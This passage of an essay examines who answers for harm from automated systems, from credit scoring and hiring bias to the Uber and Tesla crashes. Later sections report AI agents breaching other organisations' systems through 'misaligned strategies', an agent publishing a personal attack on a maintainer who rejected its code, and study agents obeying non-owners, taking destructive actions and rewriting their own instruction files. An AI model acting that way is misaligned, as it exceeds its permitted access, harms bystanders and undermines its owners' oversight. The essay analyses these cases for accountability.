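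In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice considered what people can demand to know about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of a poor result in an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

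Under the European ruling, a formula may stay secret from the customer, but someone independent of the company can examine it, an arrangement Loomis did not have.

The court's suggestion would help the baker. The bank might tell her that she would have got the loan if she had earned £3,000 more a year, or if she had lived two streets away. Both statements give causes without justifying the refusal. But the second gives her something to object to. She can ask why her street should matter, and the bank then has to give a reason or admit that it has none.

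Many different changes would have raised her score above 620, and somebody has to choose which to mention. If the bank tells her about her income and leaves out her postcode, its explanation is true, but she never finds out about the bias. Explanations to individuals therefore work better if an outsider can also inspect how the system treats everyone.

### Bias that nobody chose

The baker's postcode lowered her score because of an accident in the data, not because anyone at either company disliked people from her district. In 2019 the bank closed the branch there. Customers who had paid at the counter began posting cheques, which the bank often recorded a few days late. The developer trained its software on these records, and the software picked up a connection between the postcode and late payment.

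Müller notes that, strictly speaking, any dataset is unbiased only for a single kind of question. A bank's records, for example, are good evidence of when it processed a payment but poor evidence of whether a customer is reliable. Goetze thinks that bias in computer systems often has a less innocent source, namely historical data from biased human decisions. In both cases, the developer used records for a purpose they didn't suit.

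Another source of bias is the target, which is what the software is trained to predict. It often stands in for something harder to measure. The bank wants to know who will eventually repay, but the developer may have trained the software to predict who will miss a payment in the first year, because those results come in sooner. A baker who sells little in January may miss one payment and still repay the whole loan.

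Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a serious case of this in 2019, in a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developer wanted to find the sickest patients but had it predict their future medical costs. Because less was spent on black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program underestimated how ill black patients were, even though it didn't use race as an input. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

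A threshold can treat groups unequally even when the score is accurate. Suppose a bank's software rates loan applicants either "good", of whom 80% repay, or "doubtful", of whom 40% repay, and the bank lends only to those rated good. These repayment rates are the same in two districts with 1,000 applicants each.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated good | 800 | 400 |
| Rated doubtful, and refused | 200 | 600 |
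| Would repay | 640 + 80 = 720 | 320 + 240 = 560 |
| Refused although they would repay | 80 of 720 (11%) | 240 of 560 (43%) |

A rating means the same thing in both districts, yet a reliable person from District B is almost four times as likely to be refused as one from District A. The bank could even out these refusals by lending to some of the doubtful applicants in District B, but then it would treat people with the same rating differently depending on where they live.

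COMPAS set off a dispute of this kind. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who were not charged with a new crime within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk but only 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true, as in the two districts. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect predictor generally can't be fair in both senses if the groups reoffend at different rates. Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and Müller is right that a technical fix can't replace that decision.

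Someone may still be responsible for such results. The bank may not have intended to refuse so many reliable people from District B, but it could have followed up a sample of applicants and counted how many reliable ones it had refused. If it never checked its refusals by district, it has a poor excuse for not expecting them.

### Who made the decision?

If the baker complains, the bank may say that the score came from the developer. The developer may say that it only supplied a number, and that the bank decided whom to refuse. This is the problem of many hands. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a version of it in 2023.

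The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that its customers, such as the bank, made the decisions. Europe's restriction covers only fully automated decisions, so it mattered whether producing a score was itself a decision.

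The EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law's protection, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the bank's decision and the bank couldn't explain SCHUFA's score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

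This is sensible because it ties the duty to explain to actual influence over the result. A bank can't escape the duty just by having an employee click "refuse". But "draws strongly" is open to dispute. If the baker's bank had a loan officer who approved one in every hundred people scoring below 620, the score would still decide nearly all of those cases. If he approved thirty in every hundred, a court would find it harder to decide whether the bank drew strongly on the score.

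*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) raises a similar question about hiring. Derek Mobley, a black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and got none of them. He says he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. His résumé lists his 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically black college for men. Software with no field for age, race or sex could still pick up all three from that line, as could a recruiter.

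Workday denies discriminating. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* quotes its spokesperson as saying that "our customers maintain full control of their hiring process". Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead in July 2024 on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She observed that employers can't escape liability for discrimination by delegating functions such as hiring to somebody else. She rejected the claim that Workday intended its customers to use the tools in a discriminatory way, but kept the claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it.

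In June 2026 Lin also refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. Workday says its technology looks only at job qualifications, but that doesn't fully answer the claim, because an employer may regard an unbroken work history as a qualification.

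The case began in 2023 but is still at an early stage. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Hoff (2026) reported in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that the applicants asked her in September 2026 to certify wider classes for age, sex, disability and race. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age group. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anybody.

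Workday's latest arguments, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), show how hard it is for outsiders to prove bias. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. An applicant can hardly know whether they did, because employers switch on and configure the features out of applicants' sight. Workday also says that the applicants' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged contained no ages. Leaving age out of the data prevents anyone from counting how older applicants fared, even though it may look like a protection against bias.

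Workday makes a stronger point about the applicants' statements, which report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that the software caused it, but the software may still have had an effect. If, for example, employers reject 90% of older applicants without the software and 95% with it, most of those applicants will have the same experience either way, but the software will have halved the number who get through. Detecting that effect would require figures for large numbers of applicants.

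### Do human reviewers remove bias?

A bank could try to solve all three problems at once by having a person review each score. But automation bias may lead the reviewer to miss the software's errors, and the review may not reduce discrimination, since a reviewer can follow good advice for one group and ignore it for another.

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked more than 500 people online to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw a computer's estimate first made better predictions than those who didn't, but worse ones than the computer alone. When the computer's estimate pushed participants towards a higher risk, it influenced them about a quarter more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. So the same score for a black and a white defendant could still widen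 the gap in how participants rated their risk. The participants weren't judges, had only short descriptions to go on, and didn't decide whether anyone went to jail, so their behaviour is weak evidence about courtrooms.

Alex Albright studied real judges in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the default, and did so more often for black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants with the same rating. The score can't explain this difference, because the defendants had the same rating. The judges may have seen something relevant in court that Albright's data lacked, but if not, their review introduced the bias.

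In later work on Kentucky, Albright found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions about 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point to it if a released defendant commits a violent crime. This is another reason to doubt that the person who signs a decision controls it.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a larger experiment on hiring and lending. In it, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany chose between candidates with advice from an AI system. Some got advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair, and both groups were equally likely to follow the advice. The fair system made their choices less biased by gender, though their own prejudices still had some effect.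 In interviews, professionals said they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

It isn't surprising that the reviewers missed the discriminating system, because bias is usually a pattern across many decisions. Suppose software refuses 30 of every 100 applicants from the baker's district and 20 of every 100 equally reliable applicants from elsewhere. Ten of the 30 refusals are due to bias, but a loan officer who reads all 30 files may find a plausible ground for each one. Like the man with ten screens, the officer is in the wrong position to see the problem. Someone who compared the refusal rates could see it without reading any files, and could stop it by correcting the data or withdrawing the software.

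Reviewers can still be useful despite the findings of these studies. A loan officer, for example, could have accepted the baker's hotel contract as evidence. But a bank that employs only reviewers to listen to individuals, and no auditor to count outcomes, leaves the bias in place.

### Where the parallel breaks down

Australia's Robodebt scheme deprived people of recourse even though its rule was simple, which is evidence that opacity isn't the main obstacle to recourse. From 2015 to 2019 the government used the scheme to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what she had reported each fortnight.

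Averaging income over a year goes wrong for anyone with irregular work. A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly report no income while she claims benefits for the other half. Her total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so under the scheme she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed benefits. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned, she would get a bill for A$6,500 when she owed nothing.

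The calculation was simple enough for a schoolchild to follow. The government often didn't explain it to the people it pursued, but an explanation alone wouldn't have been enough, because they had to prove that the debt was wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Some appealed and won, and tribunal members ruled that averaging didn't prove a debt. The government didn't contest those rulings in court, but it kept using the method on everyone else. By the time it accepted that debts based on averaging alone were unlawful, it had demanded more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

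Müller could reply that Robodebt was still a matter of power. It was, and the government's control over the rule made the scheme worse. But the harm came mainly from an unlawful method and from putting the burden of proof on the people with the fewest records. A clerk could have done the same to them by hand, only more slowly. The power relation therefore involves more than autonomy, opacity and bias, and fixing all three would not be enough to make it fair.

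An opaque system can also be under close control. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors have long prescribed drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands, relying on trials to show that they are safe and effective. A bank could similarly keep good control over software that neither it nor the developer could explain. It could lend to a random one in fifty of the applicants who score below 620, see how many repay, compare the results by district every month, and withdraw the software if it is refusing the wrong people.

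Müller mentions a view that fits this practice, which is that people have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human decision or a justification. Many applicants would be better off under this arrangement, since a well-tested score probably treats them better than a hurried loan officer. But the baker still wouldn't learn why she in particular was refused. The bank can use the monthly tests to run the software responsibly, but it would need to know more to explain her refusal.

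Bias can exist without autonomy, too. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names common among white Americans got about 50% more calls than similar résumés with names common among black Americans. People made those decisions and could have reversed any of them.

Goetze argues that the victim of a biased human decision-maker can at least ask for his reasons and take them to his supervisor or a regulator. This is an advantage only if he knows his reasons. As Müller notes, a person may be unaware of a bias and sincerely opposed to it, so how he reached his decision can be opaque even to him. If the bank went back to using loan officers, the baker could bring her hotel contract to a meeting and ask why she hadn't got the loan. An officer might still turn her down because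 of her postcode and honestly believe the reason was her income.

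## Who has been made to answer so far?

The cyclist, the baker and the supervisor with ten screens are invented, but prosecutors, juries and companies have had to decide who should answer for harm in a few real cases. Four questions help to compare these cases: who could have prevented the harm, who knew of the risk, who got the blame, and who paid or was punished. The first two roughly match the control and knowledge conditions, so if responsibility followed those conditions, all four questions would have the same answer. In the dispute over Air Canada's chatbot, that answer was the airline, which ran the chatbot, could have checked its answers, and had to pay. The answers differ more when somebody had the job of watching the machine.

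### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road while Uber's software drove, and to take over in an emergency.

The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame for them. It reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and cameras:

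| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Tracks her but doesn't predict her path | Still looking down as the car leaves a bend, where an attentive driver would see Herzberg |
| 2.1 | Doesn't brake for her | Still looking down, though full braking now would stop the car in time |
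| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent, and holds back the brakes for a second | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Doesn't brake hard, because braking can no longer prevent the crash | Hasn't yet reacted |
| 0.02 | Disengages because Vasquez takes the wheel | Begins to steer away |

The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it didn't use her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

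Vasquez could have prevented the death. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. Uber could also have prevented it in several ways. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars might have interfered with each other, and the brakes couldn't prioritize between commands from both. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

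Until about five months before the crash, Uber had put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other made notes about the software. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber also admitted that its revised software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact.

Uber knew about the risk. Its test drivers often encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and it trained them for this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against phone use, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Every car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and knew she was supposed to watch the road, but her phone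 was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak oversight of its drivers, Arizona's lax supervision of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. The NTSB did not judge what anyone deserved, though people can easily read "probable cause" as a verdict of guilt.

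The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report on Uber's safety failures, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. The office gave no further explanation (Jones Day, 2019), so it's impossible to tell whether the prosecutor thought that Uber had been careful enough or that Arizona's criminal law didn't cover its kind of carelessness.

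Prosecutors did charge Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone. He said she had been looking at a work phone while the television show played on another. The prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

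Uber required its safety driver to watch the road and also to record unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away now and then. The tablet's data show that she wasn't using it just before the crash, so this extra duty explains little about why she didn't see Herzberg in time. The duty is more relevant to judging Uber, which had also made the driver's already difficult job harder by removing the second person from the car.

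Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash, but only its employee was punished.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people may wrongly hold a human responsible for an automated system over which that human had limited control. The term compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

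Her examples include the accidents at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and on Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a control panel light led operators to think that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to automation had to fly by hand in the dark. They stalled the aircraft, and everyone aboard died. Early accounts of both accidents focused on human error. John Naughton, in an Observer column republished on his blog Memex, wrote that Uber's safety driver was in the same position as these operators and pilots.

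Elish claims that the person who gets the blame had little control, and that the people who had more control get less blame than they should. Vasquez's case supports the second claim better than the first. She couldn't change the software, but she had a brake pedal and a clear view of the road if she looked up. A driver in an ordinary car who kills somebody while watching television has no excuse, and Vasquez had even been told that her job was to watch the road.

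In her defence, people are bad at monitoring machines, as Bainbridge argued, and the car had handled this road many times before. The NTSB treated her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, a supervisor's tendency to watch a machine less carefully because it rarely fails. But complacency explains a wandering mind better than it explains watching a television show, and the NTSB also called her behaviour deliberate. She seems blameworthy, though less so than she would be if Uber had given her a job that people do well and had checked that she was doing it.

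A prosecutor might add that one person's guilt doesn't excuse another's, so Uber's failures were no defence for Vasquez. That's right, but it doesn't answer the complaint about Uber. If there was an injustice, it was more that prosecutors found nothing to charge the company with than that Vasquez was convicted. The imaginary supervisor with ten screens is a much clearer example of a moral crumple zone, because he was helping another van and had only three seconds to react. A court that convicted him would be wrong about his guilt as well as too lenient on his employer.

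### A third of the fault

The American lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla* had a different outcome. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and crashed into a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

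McGee could have prevented the crash by leaving the phone on the floor. Like the Tesla driver who died in 2016, he was supposed to keep watching the road. Tesla said McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. But Tesla had decided where Autopilot would work and how closely the car would check that its driver was paying attention. It had reason to know that drivers might stop watching, because after the 2016 crash the NTSB had asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged.

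In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), it awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. These sums are Tesla's share of total losses of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owes about $243 million. McGee, who bore the other 67% of the fault, had already settled with the victims.

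Tesla owes nearly three-quarters of the about $329 million in compensatory and punitive damages, though its share of the fault is much smaller. Its lawyers and supporters have focused on this mismatch. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

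The argument is weaker than it looks, because a percentage of fault compares one party's contribution with another's, whereas punishment depends on how bad a party's own conduct was. If two people injure a stranger, one through carelessness and the other through malice, a jury might decide that the careless one contributed more and still want to punish only the malicious one. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is more relevant, and the appeal may well depend on whether the evidence showed otherwise.

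District Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Business groups have backed Tesla there, some of them in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also backed the company, joined by those of Georgia and Alabama. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the $42.6 million in compensatory damages, which would cut them from $200 million to about $128 million.

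The victims' side responded in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Mike Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, Law360, 2026). In November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). No ruling on the appeal is known yet, so the verdict stands, but Tesla may never have to pay it.

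If the victims are right, Tesla affected what McGee knew as well as what his car did. A driver who overestimates his car because its maker encouraged him to is less at fault for trusting it, and the maker is more at fault. The jury seems to have allowed for this by assigning most of the fault to McGee but some to Tesla. The jurors could divide responsibility between a driver and a company in one verdict, whereas the Arizona prosecutors had to decide separately whether to charge Vasquez and whether to charge Uber.

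### Whom people blame

A jury's split of 67 to 33 might reflect the facts of one crash, or a general tendency to blame people more than machines. Edmond Awad and colleagues tested for this tendency in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). They asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine.

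When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control of the car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The Tempe crash fits the second case, since the software failed to predict Herzberg's path and Vasquez failed to intervene.

The researchers concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars. They also worried that juries setting the standards for shared control might fail to regulate the cars' safety properly, and suggested that national laws might be needed instead. *Benavides* is some evidence against this worry, because a jury that put most of the fault on the driver still imposed a very large penalty on the manufacturer. But one verdict can't show what juries usually do. The study's participants read short descriptions,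 whereas the jurors in Miami heard weeks of evidence about Tesla's decisions. A person who reads that "the car" made a mistake may not think about who designed it.

The result only partly fits Elish's account. Participants blamed the machine when it alone was at fault, rather than always blaming the nearest human. They seem to blame the machine less once the human has also made a mistake. A company that wants to protect its product from blame therefore has a reason to give its human supervisors a task at which they will sometimes fail.

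Later experiments suggest that people also blame software that only gives advice. *Intelligence brings responsibility*, by Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy (2023), compared drivers who used an AI warning system with drivers who used a simple mechanical one. Participants called both systems tools, but held only the AI system responsible alongside the driver. They gave it more credit for accidents avoided than blame for accidents that happened. There is less evidence about AI agents that act for long periods without a person beside them, when there may be no obvious human mistake to blame.

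### Agents in other organisations' systems

Several such cases came to light in 2026. OpenAI said that its agents had compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents also targeted an Australian government website that contained health information. Anthropic said that its Claude models had breached three companies' systems since April. Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test.

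Nobody in these cases had a role like Vasquez's. The developers were the obvious candidates for who could have prevented the harm, since they built the models and had them tested or put to work. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, quotes OpenAI as calling the Hugging Face breach "the most severe activity of this kind" that it had found from its models. OpenAI attributed the breach to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways that their developer didn't want.

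OpenAI thus accepted that the agents were its own and offered an explanation, which is a first step toward answering for them. But the explanation is mostly about causes. An outsider whose systems an agent entered would also want to know what OpenAI had done to stop its models from using such strategies, and whether that was enough. OpenAI has said that it notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activities.

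Meta placed part of the responsibility on Irregular, an independent company that tests its models' cybersecurity abilities. According to The Indian Express, Meta said Irregular had made a configuration mistake. Irregular didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. If there is a crumple zone here, it is a contractor rather than an employee. Meta's description of the cause may be accurate, but Meta chose the tester and supplied the model, so it should also say what it had done to prevent a mistake by Irregular from harming a stranger.

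The consequences so far have been limited. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he had no plans to sue OpenAI, though he warned of cyberattacks by agents whose creators aren't accountable for them. Two other parties have sued. One of them, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), brought a case under California's laws on computer access and unfair competition. LASST says OpenAI can't escape the consequences of unsafe actions by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI is contesting the suit and points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development work and held back a model that didn't meet its safety standards.

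Those are mostly steps that OpenAI took after the breach. They are relevant to whether OpenAI is behaving responsibly now, and a court might consider them if it had to decide what OpenAI must do next. But they don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care beforehand.

Uthmeier, the attorney general who wants the Tesla verdict erased, filed the second suit, against both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He has asked for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party. Much of the case concerns how OpenAI advertises ChatGPT and offers it to minors, so even a complete victory for Florida wouldn't necessarily settle who answers for the breaches. But by naming Altman personally, the suit raises a question that Arizona's prosecutors passed over, which is whether senior people in a company should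 answer for risks they allowed.

Both suits were pending in November 2026. As of December, no court is known to have fined a developer or ordered it to pay damages over these incidents. The facts are also harder to establish than they were after the crash in Tempe, where a federal agency had the car's data and published its findings. Much of what outsiders know about the agents comes from the developers. In another case, independent researchers linked an attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating.

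### Why intent is hard to prove

Anyone who thinks of these incidents as hacking might expect the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to apply. It forbids people to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and it lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000.

When a person breaks into a system, the act usually shows intent. Someone who guesses a colleague's password and reads her email can hardly claim it was an accident. When an agent enters a system, the people responsible for it may be asleep, so a victim who sues has to find evidence of intent somewhere other than the act itself.

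The first place to look for intent is the agent's records, which may contain something that reads like a plan to get into the system. But The Indian Express reports that several law firms have told their clients that no court has yet decided how to determine intent when a program, rather than a person, causes the intrusion. Even if a court found that the agent had acted intentionally, it would need a further reason to attribute that intention to the developer.

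The next place to look for intention is among the developer's staff. If an engineer noticed that an agent was inside a stranger's system and let it carry on, that would make the case much easier. If nobody noticed, a victim can usually show at most that the staff were careless, which falls short of intention.

Dickinson Wright points out that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, describes a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. A developer can't then dismiss what its agent did as somebody else's act. But when an employee breaks into a rival's computer for his firm, a court can sometimes attribute both the act and the intention to the firm. If software does it, the court can attribute only the act, because an instrument has no intentions.

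Gervais and Nay propose that courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional when applying a particular rule, which would supply the missing intention. This would be a bigger step under this Act than in a dispute about a sale, because the Act also creates crimes, and a fictional intention is weak grounds for imprisoning someone.

The closest ruling came on 5 August 2026, when an appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that agents made by Perplexity, an AI company, had broken the Act by covertly accessing private customer accounts. But those agents were acting on behalf of human users, so the decision does not settle what happens when no user asked for the access.

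Victims may do better by claiming negligence, which requires no intention. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against a harm it could have foreseen. The first company whose agent broke into a stranger's system might say that nobody had expected it, but that defence gets weaker with each incident because later developers could have read about the earlier ones. A new California law also stops defendants from escaping liability by blaming the technology itself, though they may still argue that others share the responsibility.

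A strict test of intent would also give firms a reason to keep their instructions to agents vague, because liability would depend on proving that somebody had asked for the wrongdoing. People in an experiment had a similar reason to be vague. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues had participants report die rolls for money, either personally or through a machine. Participants cheated far more when they could give the machine a general goal, such as making more profit, than when they had to report the numbers themselves, since the general goal let them benefit from a lie without telling it.

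### A contributor without a name

In the breaches, everyone knew which company to ask. It was less clear whom to ask when an AI agent caused trouble for the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 the agent, which ran on a platform for personal agents called OpenClaw, proposed a change to the library's code from an account named crabby-rathbun. The maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the change because the project doesn't accept contributions from autonomous agents. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of insecurity.

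*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares how six open-source organisations deal with such contributions. Open-source projects let anyone propose changes, but their rules assume that each change has a person behind it who can vouch for where the code came from and answer a reviewer's questions. The agent also sent a proposal to SymPy, a mathematics library whose rules didn't mention autonomous agents. Someone wrote on SymPy's mailing list that its policy assumed a human operator, and that with an agent "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing".

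That could mean that no human is responsible, or that nobody can find the human who is. The second is more plausible, because somebody has to install an OpenClaw agent, connect it to a model and give it access to accounts. That person could have required approval before it published anything about a named individual. The case would then resemble a hit-and-run, where the driver who leaves is as responsible as one who stays, but the victim has nobody to question or sue. Matthias's argument may not apply here, because it concerns machines that nobody sufficiently controls, and an anonymous owner could have had plenty of control.

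*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much control such owners have. The study ran OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. It distinguishes an agent's owner, who sets it up and can withdraw its permissions, from its provider, the company that supplies the model, and notes that both shape how the agent behaves. Most of the agents' actions began with a human instruction. Even when told to act autonomously, the agents tended to ask their owners for detailed directions, and most actions that looked autonomous still involved some human oversight.

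The agents in the study also complied with people who weren't their owners, took destructive actions, and could rewrite their own instruction files. An owner may therefore have started an agent without choosing or foreseeing a particular action it took. The task-scheduling software was also faulty during the study, which may have made the agents more dependent on people. The findings are a reason to look for an owner behind an agent like crabby-rathbun, but they don't show that this owner asked for the attack on Shambaugh.

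The model's provider is easier to find but has a weaker connection to the post. It supplied a model that could write an insulting article, as many models can, and it may have known nothing about matplotlib. Asking the provider to answer for every post would be like asking a telephone company to answer for every abusive call. It would be fairer to ask whether the provider could trace a harmful agent to a customer and would stop serving that customer after a complaint.

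Shambaugh had only applied his project's rules, yet he was the one harmed. The agent's proposed code change was rejected, which is no punishment for a program. Matplotlib can ban an account and report it to GitHub, the website that hosts the project, but an owner who has risked neither money nor reputation may open another account.

LLVM, a project that makes tools for programmers, has a stricter rule. Contributors may use AI, but they must read what it writes, they remain "fully accountable" for it, and they should be able to answer questions about it during review. Manita and Amari consider this more demanding than the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, because contributors have to show that they understand the code. The rule suits code review because a project can refuse any change that comes without a person to explain it. It would have helped Shambaugh less, because the agent didn't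 need the project's permission to publish a blog post about him.

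## How should responsibility be assigned before harm occurs?

LLVM's rule settles who is responsible for a piece of code before anyone finds a fault in it. Lawmakers can do the same for driverless vans and AI agents, and they have several kinds of rule to choose from. A good rule would place responsibility on people who can prevent harm, ensure that victims are compensated, and require someone to explain what happened, but it is hard to find a single rule that does all three.

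### Who would pay the cyclist?

Suppose the cyclist's broken leg costs her £50,000. The kind of rule determines whom she can claim it from and what she has to prove:

| Rule | Who pays | What she has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Anyone whose carelessness injured her | That the chain, the developer or the supervisor failed to take reasonable care |
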